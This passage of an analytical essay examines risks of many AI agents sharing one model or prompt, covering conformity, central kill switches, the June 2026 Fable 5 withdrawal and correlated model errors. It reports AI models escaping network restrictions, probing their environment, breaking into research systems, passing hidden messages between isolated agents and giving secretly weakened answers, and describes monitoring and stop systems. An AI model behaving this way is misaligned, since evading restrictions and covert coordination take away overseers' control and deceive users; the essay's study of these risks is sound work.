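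In another version, every agent also read eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Suppose the value has just risen to $120 while the price is still $100. An agent should buy, but if it believes the comments, it will estimate the value at less than $100 and sell. If one agent mistakenly sells q units, the price falls by δq/N, but if all N agents do, it falls by δq.

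When all the traders were AI agents, the false comments raised tracking error to five to seven times its level in a market of noise traders alone. Every order moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 68% did so with false comments for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The figure was 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, which means it was wrong more often than random traders would be.

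The agents all read the same comments, but a faulty line in a shared system prompt could mislead every copy in the same way. The simulation probably overstates the danger to a real market, where better-informed traders could profit by buying the underpriced asset. The comments also contained an explicit instruction to use the lower value, so the test measured obedience as well as judgement.

### Prices and purchases

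Ordinary commercial edits can have collective effects too. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), agents setting prices for competing firms kept prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid price wars. Seemingly innocuous phrases in their prompts substantially changed how far above that level prices rose. One prompt, for example, mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. A firm might welcome a phrase that raises its profits, but if its competitors' agents have the same phrase, customers may not be able to find a lower price elsewhere.

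Changing the model behind a shopping agent can shift sales from one company to another. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents choose among eight products on a mock shopping site. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's purchases shifted substantially between products, and the agent switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top row.

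A customer may be equally happy with either watch, so testing one purchase at a time would reveal no fault. But suppose 100,000 customers use the same agent to buy a watch, and a new model cuts the Fitbit's share from 45% to 25%. Its maker loses 20,000 sales without having changed the product or the price. Real shifts would probably be smaller, because Allouah and colleagues didn't tell the agents what the customer wanted, and differences in real customers' requests would spread out their agents' choices.

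### Letting agents see what others do

A developer might also edit agents so that they can see one another's past choices. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small Qwen model play six games and varied how many of the other agents' past actions each copy could see.

More information tended to help, or at least do no harm, when each agent's interests matched the group's. It tended to hurt when agents were tempted to contribute too little or to crowd the same place. In the public goods game, the group did best when agents couldn't see one another's individual choices. The researchers suggest that seeing others makes agents copy them, which spreads bad habits as readily as good ones. The pattern held across all six games, but the researchers tested only one model.

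### Conventions that no single agent prefers

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because others do, such as driving on a particular side of the road. Agents that work together might need conventions for naming files or marking a task as finished. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how such conventions form among 24 copies of the same model.

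In each step, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. A copy could see its own last five encounters, but its prompt didn't mention a wider group. The researchers tried three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with every model the whole population settled on one letter. Groups of up to 200 also agreed.

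Some letters won more often than others, even when individual copies had no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with no history chose each about half the time. After two failed encounters, a copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 84.8% of cases, while a copy that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q in only 45.1%. If the model treated the letters alike, the two figures would be equal.

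A tester who questioned only fresh copies could therefore find no bias and still release an agent whose copies consistently favour one option as a group. Testing a small group may not be enough either. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can amplify a model's biases, create new ones or override its preferences. The outcome depends non-linearly on group size, and matches a mathematical model's predictions only above a critical size.

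Larger groups of agents may also be able to agree as models improve. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that the largest group that could agree grew exponentially with a model's language ability. The agents in that experiment saw everyone else's choice between two arbitrary options and then chose again. Öz (2026) gives limits of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reached agreement even in a group of 1,000, the largest tested.

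### How small a changed minority can be

Once a population had settled on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used another one. The share of such agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. Copies of Llama 3.1 switched from the weaker of two letters to the stronger one without any such agents. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

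No single percentage of changed agents is safe for every population. Flint, Aiello and colleagues found in *Indirect tipping* (2026) that, for one pair of words, changing 3% of agents could convert a population from one word to the other, but converting it back took more than 63%. In smaller groups, the threshold also varied with group size and sometimes from run to run.

These results suggest that an edit applied to a few copies could change the behaviour of copies that never received it. Copies with a typical edit would probably influence the others less than the fixed agents in these experiments did, because the fixed agents never adapted to anyone else. Most edits only make a behaviour more likely, and the edited copies can still conform to the rest.

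The effect of a changed minority can also outlast the edit, as De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed with groups of 50 copies. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions or preferences. One copy at a time saw what all the others supported and then chose a side, without remembering earlier rounds. Nearly all the results fitted one formula for the probability of choosing the first side:

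P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is the share of agents on the first side minus the share on the second. The strength of conformity is β, and h is the model's own lean towards the first side. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. When β is above 1 and the lean is weak enough, a group can remain on the side that its members would not otherwise favour. The lean must be smaller in size than

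√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Suppose a model has h = 0.3 and β = 2. The limit is then 0.27, so a group that starts on the wrong side will return to the right one. Now suppose an edit tells agents to pay more attention to their colleagues, and this raises β to 3. The limit rises to 0.43, and a group can remain stuck with about 98% of agents on the wrong side.

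Testing one agent could make this edit look like an improvement. If the other agents are evenly divided (m = 0), the edit raises the tested agent's chance of choosing the right side from 77% to 86%. The edit does harm only when most of the other agents are already wrong.

In the experiments, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a group of Gemma 3 27B agents in this way, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In some cases, fixed agents making up less than 10% of the population moved it to the other side, and it stayed there after the researchers removed them. Rolling back an edit in the few copies that received it might therefore not return the rest of the population to its earlier view. De Marzo and colleagues call these states misaligned because the group goes against its own lean. Some of the pairs were harmless, such as cats or dogs, so the percentages don't measure how often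 groups would adopt dangerous views.

### From games to deployed agents

The experiments on conventions and opinions leave out most of what agents do at work. The agents had no tools and no real task, and many of the models were small or are now old. Some of the games had no right answer, so an agent had little reason to resist the majority.

Agents follow the majority less automatically when they can reason about an answer. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 communities, typically of 32 agents, that exchanged arguments for eight rounds. On mathematics problems, wrong majorities became correct more often than correct ones became wrong. On political statements, discussion often moved the group's opinions towards the political right. This suggests that a shared bias matters more for questions of judgement than for work that agents can check.

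Another objection, from Barrie and Törnberg, is that the models may have read about these experiments during training, so they can recognise the naming game and reproduce the agreement they expect. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that the models they asked believed they were playing against one partner, not in a population. Prior knowledge of the game also wouldn't tell the models which letter to choose or explain why a minority could overturn an established choice. This defends the results within the game well, but it doesn't show that agents would form conventions elsewhere.

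Agents don't always reach agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked agents to agree on a number in which none of them had a stake. The agents often failed, even when none were disruptive, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were stalled discussions or timeouts. In the other experiments, agents chose between two options on a list, which is much easier than settling on a number through several rounds of negotiation. That simpler design may partly explain why they agreed so easily.

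The largest test outside the laboratory also found little mutual influence. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) analysed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million registered accounts. The average content of posts soon stabilised, but individual posts remained varied. Agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and no lasting leaders emerged. Moltbook's agents gained nothing by matching one another, unlike players of the naming game.

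On Moltbook, what an agent wrote seemed to depend mainly on its underlying model or initial prompt. If this is typical, editing a few agents would have little influence on the rest, but editing a shared model or prompt would still change every agent directly. The two-road result depends only on this direct effect. Its agents never communicated, and they caused a jam because they received the same message, responded alike and competed for the same space. Deployed agents that share a limited online service could meet all three conditions, although differences in their users' tasks and schedules would spread out some of the demand.

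Conventions can still form among agents outside such games. Flint and colleagues cite a case in which agents meant to run in isolation discovered a shared channel. The agents developed conventions for communicating within hours, and within days they converged on a course of action outside their assigned tasks.

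## What does uniform control make possible?

Rolling back an edit in only a few copies may leave a group of agents stuck on a bad convention, but rolling it back in every copy can free the group. Controlling every copy also makes it easier to repair a flaw, stop a dangerous agent and find out what an agent does.

### Repairing every copy

Suppose customers use 20 variants of an agent, and somebody finds a trick that makes any of them reveal private data. Each variant needs its own fix and its own tests. If a team takes three days on average, and repair times are independent and exponentially distributed, the expected wait for the slowest of the 20 teams is

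3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 10.8 days

One team maintaining a single version would need three days on average. The difference matters because an attacker can look for a variant that still has the flaw.

But the average customer waits three days in both cases, and if one team repairs every copy and is slow, nobody has a repaired version. The calculation also assumes that the trick works on all 20 variants. If it works on only two, the mixed population has much less to repair.

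OpenAI centrally repaired one of its models after trouble in a limited internal rollout. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model, which had worked on long mathematical problems, kept probing its surroundings after it hit restrictions. OpenAI halted access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to behave better over long tasks and rebuilt parts of its monitoring. It then brought the model back with restrictions.

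A fix applied centrally can also be too broad for every user at once. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs behind classifiers, which are separate programs that detect risky requests and divert them to a less capable model. Anthropic deliberately made the biology classifier cautious, so it also caught requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic later narrowed the classifier, and far fewer harmless requests now trigger it.

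Even a central fix may not reach every copy at once. When Anthropic updated a classifier on 6 August 2026, the change reached its own apps and developer platform first, and the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose the ability to impose a fix once they publish a model's weights.

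### When a more accurate shared model makes everyone worse off

A developer that controls every copy can also give everyone the most accurate version available. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can leave all the users worse off, even though each has good reason to adopt that version.

An invented example has the same structure as their model. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of one excellent candidate and several ordinary ones. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm has its own evaluator, who ranks the excellent candidate first 50% of the time and last otherwise, and the two evaluators make mistakes independently. Both firms can instead buy an algorithm that ranks this candidate first 70% of the time and last otherwise, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows a firm's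 chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

| | Rival uses its evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm improves its chances by buying the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both buy it, and each ends up with a 35% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, compared with 37.5% if neither had bought it. With two separate evaluators, the second firm may notice a candidate the first overlooked, so one of the firms hires the excellent candidate 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time. When both use the algorithm, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake, and the total is only 70%. The candidate is also worse off, since the chance of rejection by both firms rises from 25% to 30%.

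Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers any level of human accuracy short of perfection. For each level, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt regardless of what the other did, although they would hire better people on average if both kept their evaluators. The theorem assumes that the firms choose in random order, that the evaluators err independently and that the algorithm's ranking is identical for both. It also needs two conditions on the rankings:

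- When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either one is better on average than the second candidate on the same ranking.
- The firm that chooses second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

The model leaves out wages, candidates who refuse an offer and firms that want different skills. Sharing also isn't always harmful in the model. In the example, both firms lose only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 67% and 75%, and an edit that raised it to 80% would make sharing better for both. With many firms, the incentive to share can disappear. If ten firms used the 70% algorithm on a large enough pool, each would have a 7% chance of hiring the excellent candidate. A firm that went back to its own evaluator would have an 18.5% chance, because it alone could find the candidate when the algorithm was wrong.

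### Stopping every copy

The case for central control is stronger when an agent is doing harm and must be stopped quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that a central system can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects every research job that runs a model, whether for training, testing or processing data.

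A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the steps. A monitoring model reads an agent's reasoning and actions, and if it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job asks for model output, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay can reach 35 seconds because servers briefly store recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse requests by default.

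日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) points out that the stop happens on the servers, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If 20 companies ran their own variants, each would need such a system, and somebody would have to persuade all 20 to use one.

A fast way to halt an agent doesn't help until somebody decides to use it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through, and an employee responded within another three minutes. An automatic stop should have ended the run but failed, and staff took about two and a half hours from the alert to shut the run down manually.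 If the employee had responded by ordering a halt that took 35 seconds to complete, the run would have ended about 16 minutes after that first question.

OpenAI already had a rule for such cases. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a process is halted if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. In September the company took about five times as long. When it decided to act more broadly, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, 日本時事新聞 reports.

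Control Room covers research jobs, not customers' copies. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down its public services, which run on a more centralised system, according to 凤凰网. Experts cited by Stan doubt that a switch is enough to shut down a large commercial model, because the model runs in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when parts fail. The developer may not control all of these data centres.

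Restarting can itself cause a failure. In one incident described by OpenAI, a circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models. Automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once and took many model servers out of service, which disrupted several models for about 30 minutes.

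### The June 2026 withdrawal

Customers experienced a population-wide stop in June 2026. Asia Times notes that it came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which has the same underlying abilities as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. On 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order included its own foreign employees.

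MarketScale, a business publication, reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order didn't cover.

The State of AI reports that running sessions ended in errors and that new requests went to a weaker model. Paying businesses lost access at the same time as free users. According to MarketScale, companies in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure lost tools they had built into their daily work. Few customers could have depended heavily on models that were three days old, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A sudden stop would do more damage to customers who had relied on a model for a year and had no substitute ready.

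The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the evidence it had seen essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested the one demonstration that exploited a vulnerability and found that every other model it tried could produce it, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic lost its product and so has a stake in this account, but if the account is right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed little danger, because attackers could have used another model.

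Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports government oversight in principle but calls this decision arbitrary because no formal tests or agreed threshold preceded it. The Harvard Law Review considers the export-control rules a strained legal basis for the decision. Months later, the administration had still not published its framework for such models, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

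On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to MarketScale. The repair had a drawback for ordinary users, as Fable 5 would now pass some routine coding and debugging to the older Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026).

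As a hypothetical example of a stop of this size, if 100 million users each lose 10 cents of value a day for 19 days, the stop costs $190 million. If it would prevent a $10 billion disaster, it is worthwhile when the chance of that disaster is above 1.9%. The estimated chance changes as investigators learn more, so a stop that was reasonable on the first day may not be on the tenth.

The withdrawal also changed Anthropic's relationship with the government. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. It also planned a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which could make the next decision less arbitrary. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude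 Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let a company cut off fewer users, but would also require it to collect more information about them.

### One version to inspect

A uniform population is easier to test thoroughly. Suppose an auditor can run 20,000 tests and is looking for a fault that occurs in 1 of every 5,000 conversations. With a single version, the chance of missing the fault is (1 − 1/5,000)^20,000, or about 2%. If the auditor has to split the tests evenly among 20 variants, each gets 1,000, and the chance of missing the fault in a variant that has it rises to 82%.

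A product with one name may use more than one model. When Fable 5's safeguards divert a request, another model answers it, so an outside tester measures a mixture of models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures. On a test of agents' work, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 did itself, 17.6% for diverted tasks and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. An auditor needs to know which model answered each request, as well as how often the whole product succeeds.

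When a company publishes a single system prompt, all users can check the same instructions. This is how users found the line protecting Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt. But a company can also change behaviour outside the prompt. Anthropic's Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page safety report (its system card).

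Uniform rules can also make treatment fairer, because two people who send the same request are subject to the same policy, rather than getting answers that depend on which company's agent they reach. But if the policy is wrong about someone, that person can't get a second opinion by asking another copy. The excellent candidate in the hiring example has this problem when both firms use the same algorithm.

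### Who controls the lever?

Anyone who can repair every copy can also damage them all, and the most ordinary danger is that they do so by mistake. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software across its hundreds of server clusters to improve reliability, and all its services became slow or unavailable for more than four hours.

A mistake with a smaller reach did less damage in July 2025. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty change to a cluster that mainly handled low-priority work but also served some customers. OpenAI rolled the change back within an hour. The problems lasted about 20 minutes for one model and about 35 minutes for ChatGPT's search.

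Another danger is that an intruder could change a shared system prompt or replace the stored weights without breaking into any customer's computer. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into part of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for software packages. They also reached the internet through it. The breach involved research systems and did not edit customers' agents, but it shows that a shared internal service can give an intruder much more access than its designers intended.

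An insider may already have access, as the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt showed. Owners can use this control without breaking any rule. The weakened answers resulted from Anthropic's own policy, and a company could use the same power to favour a political cause or a business partner.

Governments can use this control through the company that owns the model. In the week Fable 5 returned, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Governments can use such power to protect the public, but also to punish a company. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that Anthropic had already refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. A judge had found that the government's earlier measures against Anthropic appeared designed to punish it. Without published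 criteria, it is hard to tell whether the June order had the same motive.

American politicians disagree about who should have the power to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. Stan reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to do so, while the AI Emergency Button Act would leave that power with companies.

### Safeguards on the lever

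Requiring two people to approve every edit protects mainly against a single insider. Suppose 50 employees can edit the prompt, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of trying to misuse it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 4.9% a year, but the chance that at least two do is only 0.12%. The second approval adds no protection if one manager can order both, so the rule doesn't protect against an owner.

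Software also has to enforce the approval requirement, or an insider can bypass it, as somebody did at xAI. Servers could reject any prompt that lacks two digital signatures, much as OpenAI's servers reject a job without permission. To avoid delays in an emergency, a company could let one person stop the agents but require two to edit or restart them.

Public change logs have somewhat better evidence behind them. Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that, after an outcry over the weakened answers, Anthropic apologised and agreed to show users when Fable 5 diverts such requests to another model. Disclosure worked here because outsiders read a very long document closely and objected loudly, but it depended on Anthropic including the paragraph. A short, dated list of edits would be easier to check, but somebody independent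 would still need to compare it with what the servers run.

Outside auditors could make that comparison. CPO Magazine reports that Illinois has passed a law requiring an annual third-party audit of AI developers' safeguards and a report within 72 hours of a critical safety failure. The audits don't start until 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), so nobody knows yet how well they will work.

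Testing by outsiders before release has limits. Anthropic reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. They found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities), but the US government learned of a narrower bypass within three days of release.

Regular drills could test the stopping system. Stan reports that on 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order that calls for a kill switch on the most advanced models and regular checks of whether it works. Two days later, OpenAI's automatic stop failed during a real incident, exposing a fault that a drill might have revealed earlier.

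## How independent are different models?

A company can limit the damage from any one developer's mistake by buying agents from several developers. This works only if their models fail on different tasks. Researchers have begun to measure whether they do, and the results depend heavily on how they define a shared failure.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore considered only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They took the answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

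| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Average agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042, with four options each | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 13% | 42% |

Every pair on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, agreed more often than random choice would predict.

On Hugging Face, with other features equal, two models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. A firm that buys the best model from each of two leading companies may therefore get less variety than it expects. Ross and colleagues found a similar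 link between capability and correlation among AI traders.

More similar errors don't necessarily mean more joint failures. Suppose two weak models each get 40% of questions wrong, independently, while two strong ones each get 5% wrong, but always the same 5%. The weak models fail together on 16% of questions and the strong ones on 5%. Switching to the strong models therefore reduces joint failures, even though the second strong model can't correctly answer any question the first gets wrong.

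### Effects on grading and hiring

Correlated errors distort tests in which one model grades another. Suppose the grader can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 correctly, all of them among those 80. If both choose the same wrong option on 12 of the 20 questions the grader misses, the grader marks those answers as correct and reports a score of 72 instead of 60. A model that is better than its grader is scored too low, because it gets no credit for correct answers to questions the grader gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found both distortions in the leaderboard data, and inflated scores were especially common among models from the grader's own company.

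They also had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that were filling the same kind of job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, would get none. When the 20 firms used different models, the share was around 20%. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion but left far more than independent decisions would. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

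The results were less favourable to diversity in a further simulation, where each of 30 firms could hire one person and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, when all the firms used one model, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. The firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models were more correlated than randomly selected models. Using one randomly chosen model gave the firms the worst results of the model-based methods.

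Extra applications helped applicants less when all the firms used the same model. Sending 30 instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Forecasting is a harder test of independence because there is no list of wrong answers to choose from. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus had already made predictions about these events, and the outcomes were known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a forecast of 70% for an event that never happened has an error of 0.7.

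The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average is 0.77, so the formula for the effective number gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro puts the figure at 1.3. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Some of the events happened as early as 2019, so the models could have read about the outcomes during training. To check, Spiro removed the 154 questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident. The average correlation rose only slightly, to 0.78. This filter would not catch questions whose outcomes only one or two of the models had learned.

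A larger problem is that every model's error contains the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters know nothing about any of them. For each event, each forecaster tosses a separate coin and answers either 40% or 60%. Their forecasts are unrelated, but the correlation between their errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 0.96

because the outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error and the coin only 0.01. A high correlation can therefore mean that forecasters share a bias, or just that neither knows what will happen.

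Shared ignorance could plausibly explain the correlation between the models. On the 414 questions that remained after filtering, the average squared error was 0.242 for GPT-4o and 0.248 for Gemini, and a forecaster who always answers 50% would score 0.25. The Metaculus community scored 0.100 on the same questions, so the events were at least partly predictable, though people may have had more recent news than the models. Spiro compares the models' correlation with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research. That comparison is fair only if those people answered similar yes-or-no questions.

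### What would independent models look like?

Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how often independent models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that the choice of baseline can determine the result. Garg also worked on the leaderboard study, so their argument is partly a criticism of his own earlier method.

The simplest baseline uses only accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, independent models would be both right or both wrong on a share of questions equal to

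p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This assumes that all questions are equally hard. In an invented test where they aren't, half the questions are easy. A model has a 90% chance of getting each of these right, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The other half contain a trap. On these, a model has a 30% chance of being right, a 50% chance of choosing the trap and a 10% chance of choosing each of the other two wrong options. Two models take the test, and on each question they choose independently of each other.

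Each model is right 60% of the time. Both are wrong on 0.1² = 1% of the easy questions and 0.7² = 49% of the trap questions, which averages to 25% overall. They choose the same wrong option on about 0.3% of the easy questions and 0.5² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 27% of the trap questions, or about 13.7% overall. So when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 13.7/25, or about 55%, of the time.

| | Baseline that ignores difficulty | Result on this test |
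|---|---|---|
| Both right or both wrong | 52% | 70% |
| Both wrong | 16% | 25% |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 33% | 55% |

An analyst who ignored question difficulty would conclude from every row that the models depend on each other. The 55% figure is close to the 60% on HELM, even though the only link between these two models is that the same questions mislead them.

Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty on the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates the chance of a correct response as

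P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how much ability matters on that question, and Φ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. After fitting this formula to all the answers, they measured how much correlation it left unexplained. When they gave every question the same d, the models looked strongly correlated. When d could vary, the correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Zinner and Beacon Bot's adjustment for difficulty had a similar effect on older test results.

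### When the adjustment hides the problem

Adjusting for difficulty can also hide real dependence, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If ten identical copies of a model take a test and all miss the same 30 questions, the method will rate those 30 as very hard and find no remaining correlation.

When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models appeared almost unrelated, even though they probably share architectures and training data. Correlation among them emerged as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer questions that OpenAI's models missed. The same happened with 57 small models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and they seemed independent until the researchers added other types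 of model.

Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some baseline is flexible enough to make the models look independent. More data of the same kind therefore won't settle how independent the models are, and someone has to decide which causes of agreement to treat as normal. The researchers recommend basing that choice on knowledge of how the models work, testing several baselines and investigating when the results differ.

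The adjustment also treats each answer option as a separate item with its own difficulty, so a wrong option that nearly every model picks counts as a difficult item rather than a shared flaw. In the invented test, the results would be the same whether the traps were confusing or both models had learned the same false claim from the same website.

A company choosing a second model to check the first can count how often both fail on its own tasks, without settling on a baseline. In the invented test, the second model misses 25 of the 40 questions that the first gets wrong (62.5%), whatever the reason. The baseline matters when the company is deciding whether a different checker would do better. Money spent on another checker may be wasted if the task is hard for everyone, but if only language models make these mistakes, a person or a conventional program might catch what a third model would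 miss.

### Why models might converge

Researchers have proposed several causes, but the evidence for each is incomplete. The best sign that a common origin matters comes from the Hugging Face data, where Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models with different patterns of strengths. The clusters corresponded more closely to the models' developers and families than to subjects such as mathematics or reading. Models in one family tend to share data, architecture and training methods, so the clusters don't show which of these is responsible. HELM's models didn't form such clusters, which could mean that they are independent or that they are too similar for the method to tell apart.

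*Overlapping training data* is the most obvious possible cause, since all the large developers train on much of the public internet. Spiro looked for human biases that the models might have learned from it. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Metaculus users and the models had similar average errors across five subjects, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both overestimated by about 25 percentage points. Because the human forecasts came before ChatGPT, Spiro concludes that the models learned this bias from human writing rather than the reverse.

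The evidence for this is thin, because there were only five subjects and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). The shared outcomes are a problem here too. The technology figure for people rests on only 16 questions, and if by chance unusually few of those events happened, the average error would have risen for both people and models.

*Similar feedback training* could also make models converge. Developers usually fine-tune a model to produce replies that human raters prefer. Wu and others (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models write less varied code than the code they learned from, and that this narrowing is greater in models with feedback training. But this finding concerns variety within one model. Feedback makes different companies' models more alike only if it narrows them towards the same answers, which would require raters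 with similar tastes or instructions.

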